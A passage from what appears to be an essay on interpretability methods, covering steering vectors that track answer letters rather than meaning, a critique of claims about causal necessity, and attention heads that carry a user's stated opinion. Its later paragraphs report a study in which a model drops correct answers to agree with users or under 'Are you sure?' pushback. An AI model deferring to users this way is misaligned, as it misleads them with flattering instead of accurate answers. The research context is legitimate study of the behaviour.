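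Successful steering can also mislead researchers about what a model represents. The same study found that steering tended to push the model towards particular answer labels rather than towards what the labels meant. Suppose a researcher builds a vector from examples in which "A" means "positive" and then relabels the options so that "A" means "negative". If the vector still pushes the model towards "A", it controls the letter rather than the sentiment. Joshi and colleagues would say that she has found a useful way to control the output, but not a variable that the model uses to represent sentiment.

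They also annotated 186 claims in 50 papers and judged that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence supports. That proportion partly reflects word choice, as they acknowledge, because they treated verbs such as "encodes" as strong causal claims and many researchers use such words loosely.

Joshi and colleagues' view that counterfactual claims are largely unverifiable seems too pessimistic for neural networks. A researcher can run the same prompt with and without a head disabled and compare the outputs, whereas a doctor can't observe the same patient both with and without a drug at the same time. But the researcher can't determine from the two runs which other components, such as backups, to hold fixed while disabling the head. Joshi and colleagues make this point themselves when they say that claims of necessity require a model specifying what stays fixed. Writing such a model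 means describing at least part of the mechanism.

They also argue that different aims require separating a model's variables to different degrees. Steering may only require finding a group of dimensions that together hold some related concepts, while editing knowledge requires isolating individual elements. This would help explain why a rough location is so often enough for steering but so often gives disappointing results in editing, although they present the idea as a direction for research, not an established result.

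### Predicting behaviour on new inputs

Predictions about new inputs depend most on knowing the components' roles. A score is an average over the tested prompts, so you can't tell from it which other prompts are relevantly similar, whereas knowing a component's role helps you identify them. Because Wang and colleagues knew that GPT-2 discards the repeated name, they could predict that repeating Mary's name as well would confuse it.

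The heads that carry a user's opinion provide a more demanding test. If they carry the opinion, and don't just respond to a letter such as "B", they should have the same role when there are no letters. Chen and colleagues tested this with questions that the model had to answer in its own words, and eight of the ten early heads with the largest effects were the same as before. The pattern also held when the user stated the opinion only after the model had answered, and when the user described the preferred answer without using any of its words.

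This no longer held when the user only asked "Are you sure?" The model still sometimes abandoned a right answer, but a different set of heads was responsible, and they worked by suppressing the original answer. The description of the opinion heads' role explains this limit, because they carry the user's preferred answer and here the user hadn't stated one. Someone who knew only that these heads had the highest scores for sycophancy would have had no reason to expect this limit, and might have removed them and believed the problem solved.

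We couldn't predict from the components' roles alone whether the model will switch to the user's answer on a particular question. We would also need to know how strongly the user's opinion affects the output relative to the answer the model would otherwise retrieve, just as we needed to know the size of the lead to understand why Phi's signs wouldn't flip.
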